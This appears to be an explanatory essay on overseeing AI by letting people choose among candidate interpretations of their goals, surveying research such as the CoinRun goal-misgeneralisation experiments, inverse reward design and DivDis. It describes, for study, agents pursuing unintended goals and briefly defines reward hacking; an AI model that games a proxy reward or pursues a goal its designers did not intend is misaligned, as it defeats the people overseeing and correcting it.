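# Overseeing AI by choosing among its interpretations of what people want

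## What does it mean to oversee an AI by choosing its interpretation?

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and correcting it so that it does what people want. People usually do this by grading. They score or label single answers or actions, or choose the better of two, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Alternatively, the system, or a program that analyses it, can propose several interpretations, and a person chooses one. An interpretation is an account of what a person wants or of what a trained model has learned to do, and it can take the form of code, words, behaviour or features inside the model. The interpretations offered to the person are the candidates, and the candidates in one question make up its menu.

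### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun, a simple video game for testing learning agents, illustrates much of the idea. The agent starts at the far left of a level, has to get past lava and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching the level's one coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) put the coin in random places after training, and their agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

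Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to repair this while leaving the new levels unlabelled, meaning that the agent got no reward or other signal there of whether it had done well. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their agent, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), also trained on levels of that kind and then explored 50 unlabelled levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded moments of training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end, the other for reaching the coin.

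At this point, a person could choose between the two candidates. The program shows two pictures, each of a situation that one candidate scores highly, and the person picks the one that looks like success, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate supplying the reward. The researchers also built a "prudent" agent that doesn't use the person's answer and maximises the average of the two candidates. For comparison, they added a crude agent that only moves or jumps to the right.

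| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Told which candidate is right | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A coin in a random place often lies on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent that ignores it still picks it up more than half the time. The standard agent did 3.63 percentage points better, and Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this margin comes only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the standard agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, whereas the ACE agent turned back and took the coin.

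Hedging between two candidate goals added about 6.3 points over the standard agent, and knowing which goal was right added about 6.3 more, so roughly half the improvement came before any choice. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since the ACE agent kept training in levels of the new kind and the standard agent did not. The agent with the right goal still missed the coin in 28% of levels, because choosing the right goal does not give an agent the skill to reach it.

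Two things limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The 2023 algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that mattered. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels. (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, have since published a method also named ACE.) More seriously, the paper on the 2023 algorithm prints the two pictures and states which one a human would select, but the researchers did not test this with people, so the 71.70% only measures the result after someone has chosen correctly.

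### Why training left the goal open

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and a learning system trains to make that number as large as possible. In this version of CoinRun, the reward is 1 when the agent first touches the coin and 0 otherwise. Training produces a policy, which is the way the agent acts in each situation. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of the agent's situations and actions, such as one run through one level. In a training level, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the right-hand end can produce the same trajectory, in which case the trajectory doesn't show which policy the agent has.

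This is called underspecification, meaning that several different interpretations fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that it is common outside games too. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The models scored about equally on held-out data similar to the training data. But their results differed on stress tests, which check specific behaviours that matter in use. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Ordinary testing therefore gives no basis for choosing among such models.

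Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the training data leave the goal open and the agent settles on the wrong one. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or flails. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun, so it also differs from reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises as doing well by a proxy reward and badly by the true one.

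Language models can also learn a rule that fits their examples but isn't the one intended. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, gave the model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x+y−3, in which it had to ask for the unknown values first. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?". Both rules, "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something", fit the ten examples equally well.

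A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is a disagreement case, a situation in which two candidates call for different answers or actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a close relative, the "distinguishing level", in which some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly by the true one. The paper argues that rare disagreement cases do little good. Rewards are scaled so that an agent's total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

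The obvious remedy is to train on more disagreement cases, and in CoinRun it takes surprisingly few. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins everywhere. Mazes required more varied training. An agent that had learned to look for cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

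But all of these fixes need a correct reward in the disagreement cases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues list among their assumptions. Choosing among interpretations is meant for situations where the designers don't have such a reward, perhaps because they didn't foresee the case or have no rule that covers it.

### How grading works

Most preference-based grading today descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips of the agents' behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, called it a tie, or declined to compare. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these judgements, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward while people kept making new comparisons. About an hour of human feedback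 taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula.

An old statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, links judgements to rewards. If *d* is the reward of option A minus the reward of option B, the probability that a person prefers A in this model is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The learning program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

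For chatbots, the options are whole answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence: developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model limits how much the language model could exploit flaws in the reward model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this method as one part of a larger process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

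Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also more cautious and longer. This comparison leaves the reward function underspecified, because one that rewards length would fit the user's judgement as well as one that rewards accuracy. Further comparisons can separate the two only if they include cases where the two disagree, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one.

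Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward predictors and showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This rule was crude, and in some tasks it made results worse. The system therefore already contained rival interpretations, but people saw only the clips. Choosing among interpretations means showing people the rival interpretations themselves, in the hope that one answer will change the machine's estimate of what people want across a whole class of situations.

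### What people choose among, and in what form

The CoinRun candidates were reward functions that the algorithm extracted from images. A language model can also write reward functions. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a model takes a description of a system and a task and writes a batch of distinct reward functions in Python. Automatic tests then check whether each function runs and returns output of the right shape, but not whether it rewards the right thing.

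A person can also choose among readings of an instruction. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses "pick up the cup" as an example of a task description that does not fix the reward function by itself. The words don't specify, for instance, whether the cup has to stay upright. *Masked IRL* (2025), which concerns robots that learn from demonstrations and language together, likewise describes language alone as too ambiguous to capture precisely what a person intends.

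Other candidates describe what an existing model relies on. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell a well-known story, which they describe as apocryphal, about a vision system that was supposed to find tanks in forests. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on overcast days, so the system could succeed by detecting the weather. D'Amour and colleagues cite a documented case in which a program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deliberately train several rival models that fit the labelled data but disagree on new inputs.

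When a person chooses between reward functions or readings of an instruction, they are the authority on the right answer. But whether a model looks at tanks or at weather is a fact about the model, and the person can be wrong about it. Once they have settled that, they still have to judge whether it is an acceptable thing for the model to rely on.

The same candidate can be shown to the person in several forms. "Get the coin" could be a sentence or a line of code. It could be behaviour, such as a clip of an agent turning back for the coin, or a still picture of the kind Armstrong and colleagues used. It could also be a display of internal features, such as a map of the parts of the screen that raise the agent's estimate of future reward.

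The form of the evidence can change which interpretation a person chooses. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in their CoinRun agent, the component that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, the coin made no discernible difference to them, and maps of what drove them highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. A reasonable person would conclude that the agent had learned "go to the wall". The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The internal evidence favoured "go to the wall" and the behaviour favoured "keep moving right", and the designers had intended neither.

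Difficulties like these are easy to miss in a menu of two pictures. A picture of the agent beside a coin in the middle of a level fits "get the coin", but on its own it would also fit "reach the middle". The CoinRun researchers knew which candidate was right because they had built the ambiguity themselves. A user with an unfamiliar task doesn't have that advantage, and a user who picked "go right" would be training the agent to run past the coin. This kind of oversight therefore depends on whether people who are shown the candidates as code, behaviour or explanation pick the one that matches what they want, and on how often they pick another and believe that it matches.

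## What does one choice teach the machine, compared with one grade?

Suppose two candidate interpretations call for different actions in 2% of situations, and a person grades the agent's behaviour in situations picked at random. A grade can distinguish the candidates only in a situation where they differ. The chance that *n* grades all miss such a situation is 0.98 to the power *n*, so the person needs 35 grades for an even chance of reaching at least one and 149 for a 95% chance. A program that holds both candidates can instead compare them to find a situation where they differ and ask the person about it, so that one correct answer is enough to choose between them.

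In information theory, deciding between two equally likely candidates takes one bit of information. The answer to the targeted question supplies that whole bit, while a random grade supplies 0.02 bits on average, because 98 times in 100 it supplies nothing.

This comparison favors choosing because it considers only two candidate interpretations, assumes that the person chooses correctly, and doesn't let the grader pick what to grade. To drop those assumptions, we need a model of what a choice is evidence of.

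### Treating a reward function as evidence

The model comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works everywhere she tries it. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never thought about, and drives straight through it because her reward function doesn't penalise it.

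Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about a true reward function that she has in mind but hasn't managed to write down. The usual approach treats the proxy as the definition of what she wants. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the resulting behaviour scores under the true reward in her test environments. Alice's tests contained no lava. A reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, so her proxy is equally good evidence for both. The program ends up with a posterior over reward functions that is fairly narrow for the value of grass and very broad for the value of lava.

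Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a grid world with training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps in which 5% of the cells were lava. Their robot planned cautiously by drawing a sample of reward functions from the posterior and judging each step by whichever scored it worst. It avoided the lava, even in a harder version where it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did less well when Alice defined her proxy on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

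A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including good surprises such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### From one proxy to a series of menus

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for asking the follow-up questions. The program shows Alice a small menu of candidate reward functions, and she picks the one that does best in the training environment. The program then updates its posterior and builds the next menu.

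The update needs a likelihood, meaning the probability of Alice's pick if a given reward function were the true one. Let *V*ᵢ be the true reward of the behaviour that candidate *i* produces in the training environment. The model has Alice pick candidate *i* with probability

e^(β*V*ᵢ) / (the sum of e^(β*V*ⱼ) over every candidate *j* on the menu).

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably Alice picks the best candidate. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one. The program doesn't know the true reward, so it calculates how probable Alice's pick would be under each reward function it considers possible. It multiplies that probability by the function's prior probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives the new posterior.

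Here is their flight-shopping example in full. Alice is designing an agent that buys plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye, which is a flight with an overnight leg. Three flights that fit the story are:

| Ticket price | Stop? | Red-eye? | Real cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | no | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
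| $8 | yes | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice starts with a penalty on price alone, and the agent buys the $6 flight. This is the wrong flight, so she adds a $5 penalty for stops. Now the agent buys the $7 flight, which is the right one, and she considers the job done. She never penalised red-eyes, because the best flight in the training set happened to be a red-eye. The next time she needs a ticket, the agent buys a cheap red-eye when she would rather have paid more to fly by day.

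Inverse reward design alone can't fix this. If Alice's red-eye penalty is *x* dollars and the penalties for price and stops are right, the three flights cost 11 + *x*, 7 + *x* and 13, so the $7 flight costs the least for every *x* below 6. Her finished design is equally good evidence for all of those values, including zero.

The active method offers Alice two candidates that both ignore stops. One looks only at price and would buy the $6 flight. The other also penalises red-eyes, enough to buy the $8 flight. Neither would buy the flight Alice wants, but she can still pick the second, because its flight totals 13 for her and the other totals 14. Both flights have a stop, so her pick shows that avoiding a red-eye is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price. Together with the earlier design, this puts *x* between 2 and 6.

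That reasoning assumes Alice never makes mistakes. To see the effect of β, suppose the program assigns 50% probability each to *x* = 0 and *x* = 3. With β = 1 and rewards in dollars, Alice picks the daytime candidate 73% of the time if *x* is 3 and 12% of the time if *x* is 0. Her pick raises the probability of *x* = 3 from 50% to 86%. With β = 3, the same pick would raise it to 99.7%, and with β = 0.5, only to 70%.

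### Why two poor candidates can teach more than the best one

The program chooses its menus by expected information gain, measured in bits. This is the program's uncertainty about Alice's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew her true reward function. Subtracting the second uncertainty helps the program avoid questions that would teach it nothing. If two candidates would buy the same flight, Alice's choice between them is a coin toss. Knowing her reward function wouldn't make her answer any easier to predict, so the expected gain is zero.

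In the simplified flight example, with β = 1, the menu of two poor candidates has an expected gain of about 0.30 bits. Adding a third candidate that buys the $7 flight cuts this to about 0.02 bits. Alice would then pick the third candidate 94% of the time if *x* is 3 and 98% of the time if *x* is 0, so the machine would learn almost nothing about red-eyes from her answer.

Mindermann and colleagues make the general point by counting possible outcomes. A perfectly rational designer who names the best of *N* candidates can give only *N* different answers. If she compares them in pairs, she can eventually reveal her complete ranking, which is one of *N*! possible rankings. With ten candidates, that is 10 possible answers compared with 3,628,800 possible rankings.

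The true reward function can also be missing from the options the person chooses from, as long as it is among the functions that the program treats as possible. It may be missing from those too.

### Menus and sliders

A discrete menu is a short list of complete reward functions. Checking every possible menu takes a lot of computation, because 100 candidates can form about 75 million different menus of five. The program therefore builds the menu one candidate at a time, always adding the one that raises the expected gain most. In tests, this shortcut did as well as a search through 10,000 random menus.

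But long menus of complete reward functions may be hard to use, because when two candidates differ in many weights, some differences will favour one and some the other. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which the program fixes most of the weights and the person sets the remaining few. They imagine an interface where Alice moves a slider to change a weight and watches how the behaviour changes.

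The fixed weights matter as much as the free one. Suppose Alice gets a slider for the red-eye penalty while the stop penalty is fixed at $5. The agent buys the $7 flight wherever she sets the slider between 0 and 6. If the stop penalty is fixed at zero instead, the agent switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight as the slider passes 2, so she has two different choices to compare. In the experiments, optimising only the choice of slider worked well, but the program got its best results when it optimised the fixed weights too.

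The experiments used two small worlds. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some hot and worth approaching, others cold. After the program's 20 questions about one training environment, the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the program's best estimate. In most experiments, the program considered a million possible true reward functions.

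To compare menu sizes, the researchers reduced the number of reward functions to 10,000 so that they could run the original method exactly. That method amounts to a single menu of every reward function. Small menus led to lower regret after as few as five questions, even when the program picked their contents at random. Larger menus did better on the first question, when the program still had to find out what good behaviour looked like.

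Simulated designers answered all of these questions, choosing according to the formula above with β = 0.5. The program interpreted their answers using the same formula and the same β, so its assumptions matched the kind and frequency of their mistakes exactly. The simulated designers were also as accurate with long menus as with short ones. Mindermann and colleagues call this unrealistic because they suspect that real people would choose more accurately from a small set, which they leave to future user studies.

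One of their tests shows how a wrong assumption can hurt performance. The simulated designer's true reward function was quadratic, but the candidates were linear. The program did well when it allowed for the true function being quadratic. When it allowed only for linear functions, its uncertainty fell, but it still did badly in new environments.

### Later work, and some real people

No menu can reveal how Alice feels about lava if the training environment has none, a limitation that Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. One way around this is to use several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), published shortly before the active method, lets a designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combines them all into one posterior. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, shows the designer the same menu for each environment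 in a batch, takes a separate answer for each, and then moves on to a new batch that may contain new features. The agent plans cautiously in the meantime.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain, and the designer then writes a reward function for it. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tested the method by designing rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. Their designs led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the track, when the program proposed the environments than when the environments were random or rated as difficult by a simple formula. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including several in which the car broke no rules but narrowly missed another vehicle.

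*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a live test of the flight example. Its program samples candidate reward functions from its posterior, keeps a set that differ strongly, and computes the best route under each. It repeats this in many imagined environments, such as one with some roads resurfaced, and shows the person the most informative pair of routes. Each of 25 participants answered six questions per task. The table gives the median correlation between the learned and true reward functions.

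| How the program generated its questions | Tabletop task | Delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| Rival reward functions in designed environments | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the program's current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The lead over random routes was not statistically significant in the tabletop task. Participants found the questions from rival reward functions easiest to answer, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for random routes, plausibly because each route was the best one for some possible goal. But Tung and colleagues gave participants their goals (keep away from electronics, stay off asphalt), so the study measured how well people can convey a goal they already know.

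A person can also answer better if they know what the question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some features, such as how close a coffee mug gets to a person. The program discards what it learned about those features, aims its questions at them, and tells the person which feature to look at. With 12 participants and ten questions per task, the targeting and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. The researchers told the program correctly which features the teacher had neglected, but a deployed robot would have to work that out itself.

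In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations that told the person to focus on it helped for the first few questions but then made the results worse, because the answers carried no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much weight to give the feature.

In both of the 2026 studies, people compared pieces of behaviour. The reward functions stayed inside the program.

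### What mistakes cost

Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be right, and a person picks the right one with probability *p*, whichever it is. Their choice then carries 1 − H(*p*) bits of information, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The number of bits falls steeply as accuracy drops. The table uses two accuracies from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), in which 11 practitioners, given different kinds of help, chose between reward functions.

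| Accuracy | Bits per choice | Average answers needed to be 95% sure which of two is right | Minimum choices to single out one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.07 | about 15 | about 300 |
| 93% | 0.63 | about 2 | about 31 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | about 20 |

The last column is calculated as if every question split the remaining possibilities evenly. In practice a program can stop earlier, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. But it learns much less from twenty questions if the person answering is right only 65% of the time.

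A choice still supplies more information than a random grade if the chooser is right more than about 58% of the time. A perfect grader who meets a disagreement case 2% of the time supplies 0.02 bits per grade. At 65% accuracy, one choice supplies as much information as about three of these grades, and at 93% it supplies as much as about 32.

All of this assumes the mistakes are independent. Someone who misreads a candidate will probably give the same wrong answer even if asked fifteen times.

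It also assumes that the program knows how accurate the person is. Suppose it assumes 93% when the truth is 65%. After two answers that agree, it will be 99% sure of a conclusion that is right only 78% of the time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it, and their proofs explain why. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their answers for any β the program assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Setting β too low mostly makes the program slower to become confident.

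Their remedy is calibration, in which people first answer questions about a reward function already given to the program. In a study with seven users, calibration helped with demonstrations, which the interface made difficult, but made little difference to comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. In simulation, it did not help people who were systematically too optimistic about how things would turn out.

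Another problem with using β for choices among interpretations is that the formula assumes mistakes are common when two candidates are nearly equally good and rare when one is far worse. That assumption suits someone who can see both outcomes and finds them hard to rank. But someone who misreads a minus sign in a reward function can pick a disastrous candidate without hesitation, and the formula treats that pick as very strong evidence of what they want.

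### Choosing and grading as one kind of evidence

A good reply to this comparison is that a choice and a grade are the same thing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with a single formula, the one given above for Alice's menu. The kinds differ in the set of options the person chose from and in the "grounding", which is the behaviour that each option stands for.

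When someone compares two clips, the options are the clips, and each stands for itself. When someone approves or disapproves of a single clip, approval stands for what the robot did, and disapproval for what the person expected it to do. Switching a robot off means choosing "stop here and stay still" over "carry on". When a designer writes a reward function, the options are all the functions she might have written, and each stands for the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

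By this account, Alice's choice between two reward functions leads to exactly the same posterior as the statement "I prefer the $8 flight to the $6 flight". Grading can also use carefully selected questions. A program can pick clips for grading by expected information gain, and Christiano and colleagues were already showing people the clips on which their reward predictors disagreed. Much of the advantage in the opening calculation came from selecting an informative question, and much of the rest came from having only two candidates left before anyone asked it.

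I think the reply is right about the arithmetic, but some differences survive it.

The clearest difference is in what the program knows about the alternatives. A thumbs-down means "worse than I expected", and the program can't observe what the person expected. When the person chooses from a menu or between two clips, the program has a record of the alternatives. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a program that guesses the set of options wrongly may draw the wrong conclusion about the reward.

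Mindermann and colleagues point out that good questions are also easier to find among reward functions than among possible trajectories, because the space of reward functions is usually much smaller and more orderly. Setting a slider gives the machine more information than choosing between any two clips, because one setting selects from a whole range of reward functions.

The largest difference depends on what the person is judging. If Alice looks only at which flight each candidate would buy, she is grading flights. But she might read the second candidate, see that it penalises red-eyes, and pick it because she dislikes red-eyes on any route. Her choice then also applies to flights she hasn't been shown. The formula of Mindermann and colleagues doesn't account for this, since it counts only behaviour in the training environment. A program could account for it by scoring each candidate over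 a wide range of situations. One answer would then rule out far more reward functions, but a misreading would also cause harm across all those situations.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how well people read candidates compared with how well they judge behaviour. If they could tell two clips apart with 93% accuracy and the two formulas behind them with 65% accuracy, one comparison of clips would be worth nearly ten choices between formulas for deciding between those two candidates.

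## Where do the candidates come from, and what if the right one is missing?

The calculations above start from a finished set of candidates, and choosing among them only helps if at least one is close to right. The candidates mostly come from models trained to disagree with one another, from language models that write reward functions, and from programs that look for rules in preferences people have already given.

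### Models trained to disagree

Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background would both label every photograph correctly. Lee et al. designed their method, DivDis, to learn both classifiers and then find out which one the user wants.

DivDis trains one neural network with several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions from shared internal features. Every head learns to label the training photographs correctly. The heads also make predictions about a second, unlabelled set of photographs, which includes new combinations such as cows on sand. On this second set, training penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

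Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over every pair of labels *a* and *b* that the two heads can give, and *p* is how often they give them. Suppose the unlabelled set holds equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that labels the animal and a head that labels the background then agree on half of the set. Knowing one head's label doesn't help predict the other's, so the mutual information is zero, whereas it would be one bit if the two heads were identical.

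Forcing the heads to give opposite answers would not ensure that they rely on different features, because both could recognise the animal and one could reverse its answer on the unlabelled photographs. The mutual-information penalty discourages this. Anyone who knows one answer can work out the other, so opposite answers also share one bit of information. A head could still avoid that penalty by calling every unlabelled photograph a cow, which would reveal nothing about any other head's answers, but an optional extra penalty prevents this.

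After training, the program ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of those right. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee et al. tested this on collections of bird photographs and celebrity portraits, which they altered so that a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly. They scored each method on the group of images it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128 labels. Some of the advantage probably comes from the unlabelled images, which DivDis learned from and the other two methods didn't.

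Another of the researchers' comparisons shows how much good candidates matter. DivDis scored 82.4% on the bird photographs. When the researchers trained two models independently and selected between them in the same way, the score was 36.0%, barely above the 34.8% they got without selecting. Two ordinary models tend to learn the same shortcut, so choosing between them helps little.

The penalty assumes that animal and background are roughly independent in the unlabelled data. If 90% of the cows there stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, correct animal and background classifiers agree 90% of the time and share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. Training then pushes the heads away from this pair, which is the one the designers want.

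The number of heads matters too. Lee et al. made collages of four small pictures, any one of which predicted the training label, and checked for each picture whether some head had learned to use it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Picture in the collage | Best of two heads | Best of four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
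| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photographed object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Even with four heads for four features, no head learned much about the photographed object. Someone who wanted the system to rely on that object would not find a head that did, however many images they labeled.

### Language models that write reward functions

Heads in a network are unlabeled, so a person has to work out what each one relies on. A language model can write its candidates as code, which people can at least read. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a short description of a task, and asked for a reward function in Python. Their system requests 16 drafts at a time, trains an agent on each one that runs, and scores the agents with a fitness function, a measure of success that comes with the task. It then returns the best draft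 to GPT-4 with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations. The researchers did five runs of five rounds for each task, or 400 drafts per task. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

Eureka uses a fitness function to choose among candidate rewards, whereas this kind of oversight would leave the choice to a person. The fitness function already encodes the goal, so Eureka can find a reward that teaches a known goal well, but it can't determine what the goal is. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" would earn the same fitness, and the search would keep whichever trained the agent faster. That might well be "go right", since it can reward every step along the way.

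Systems from 2025 and 2026 mostly improve the search for reward functions. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including CARD, which screens drafts before the compute-intensive training, and RF-Agent, which explores them as a branching tree. MLREF itself keeps a pool of small reward components and builds each reward function as a weighted sum of them. On 17 simulated tasks, it outperformed strong earlier systems by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

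Other systems change what the language model is given. The agent in *RDA* (2026) examines recordings of the trained behaviour to diagnose what went wrong, whereas Eureka gets only numerical statistics. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a long task into short subtasks so that each needs only a simple reward. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers reward functions generated from video demonstrations. Machine-written rewards still go wrong, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the typical errors and offers a diagnostic check for catching them during refinement.

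MLREF still selects by fitness and discards any variant that falls well below the best result so far. This makes sense when the goal is known, but a good menu needs candidates that do equally well in training and lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A program that built menus would have to keep the rivals that such a search discards. MLREF's components may help in building menus, because each has a name and a plain-language description, so a person could compare two reward functions part by part.

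### Rules extracted from preference data

Where people have already compared many pairs of answers, a program can look for rules that explain their choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at each comparison and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar rules together.
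3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons, and the program counts how often the rule picks the answer that people picked.
5. The program keeps the rules that help most.

The result is a short list of principles, or constitution. To test it, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and measured how often the model's judgements matched human preferences on pairs not used to write the rules. This test shows little on ordinary preferences, because GPT-4o already agreed with people without any rules. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels, extracted rules from 65 reversed pairs, and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with the rules and 27% without them. With 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 61% and 34%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules, so a rule's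 value also depends on the model applying it.

The method can lose good rules. Findeis and colleagues warn that with too few groups in the second step, some good rules may never be tested. By default, the program also drops any rule relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. This could remove a rule against helping people make poisons, which might matter more than all the others but apply to only one comparison in a thousand.

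In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair. This network describes each difference using about 4 features from a list of 32. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimated how strongly each one predicted people's choices. Across the datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model whose workings people can't interpret averaged 0.766. When the researchers compared the features with reasons annotators had written down, at least one feature used to describe the pair matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the unused ones.

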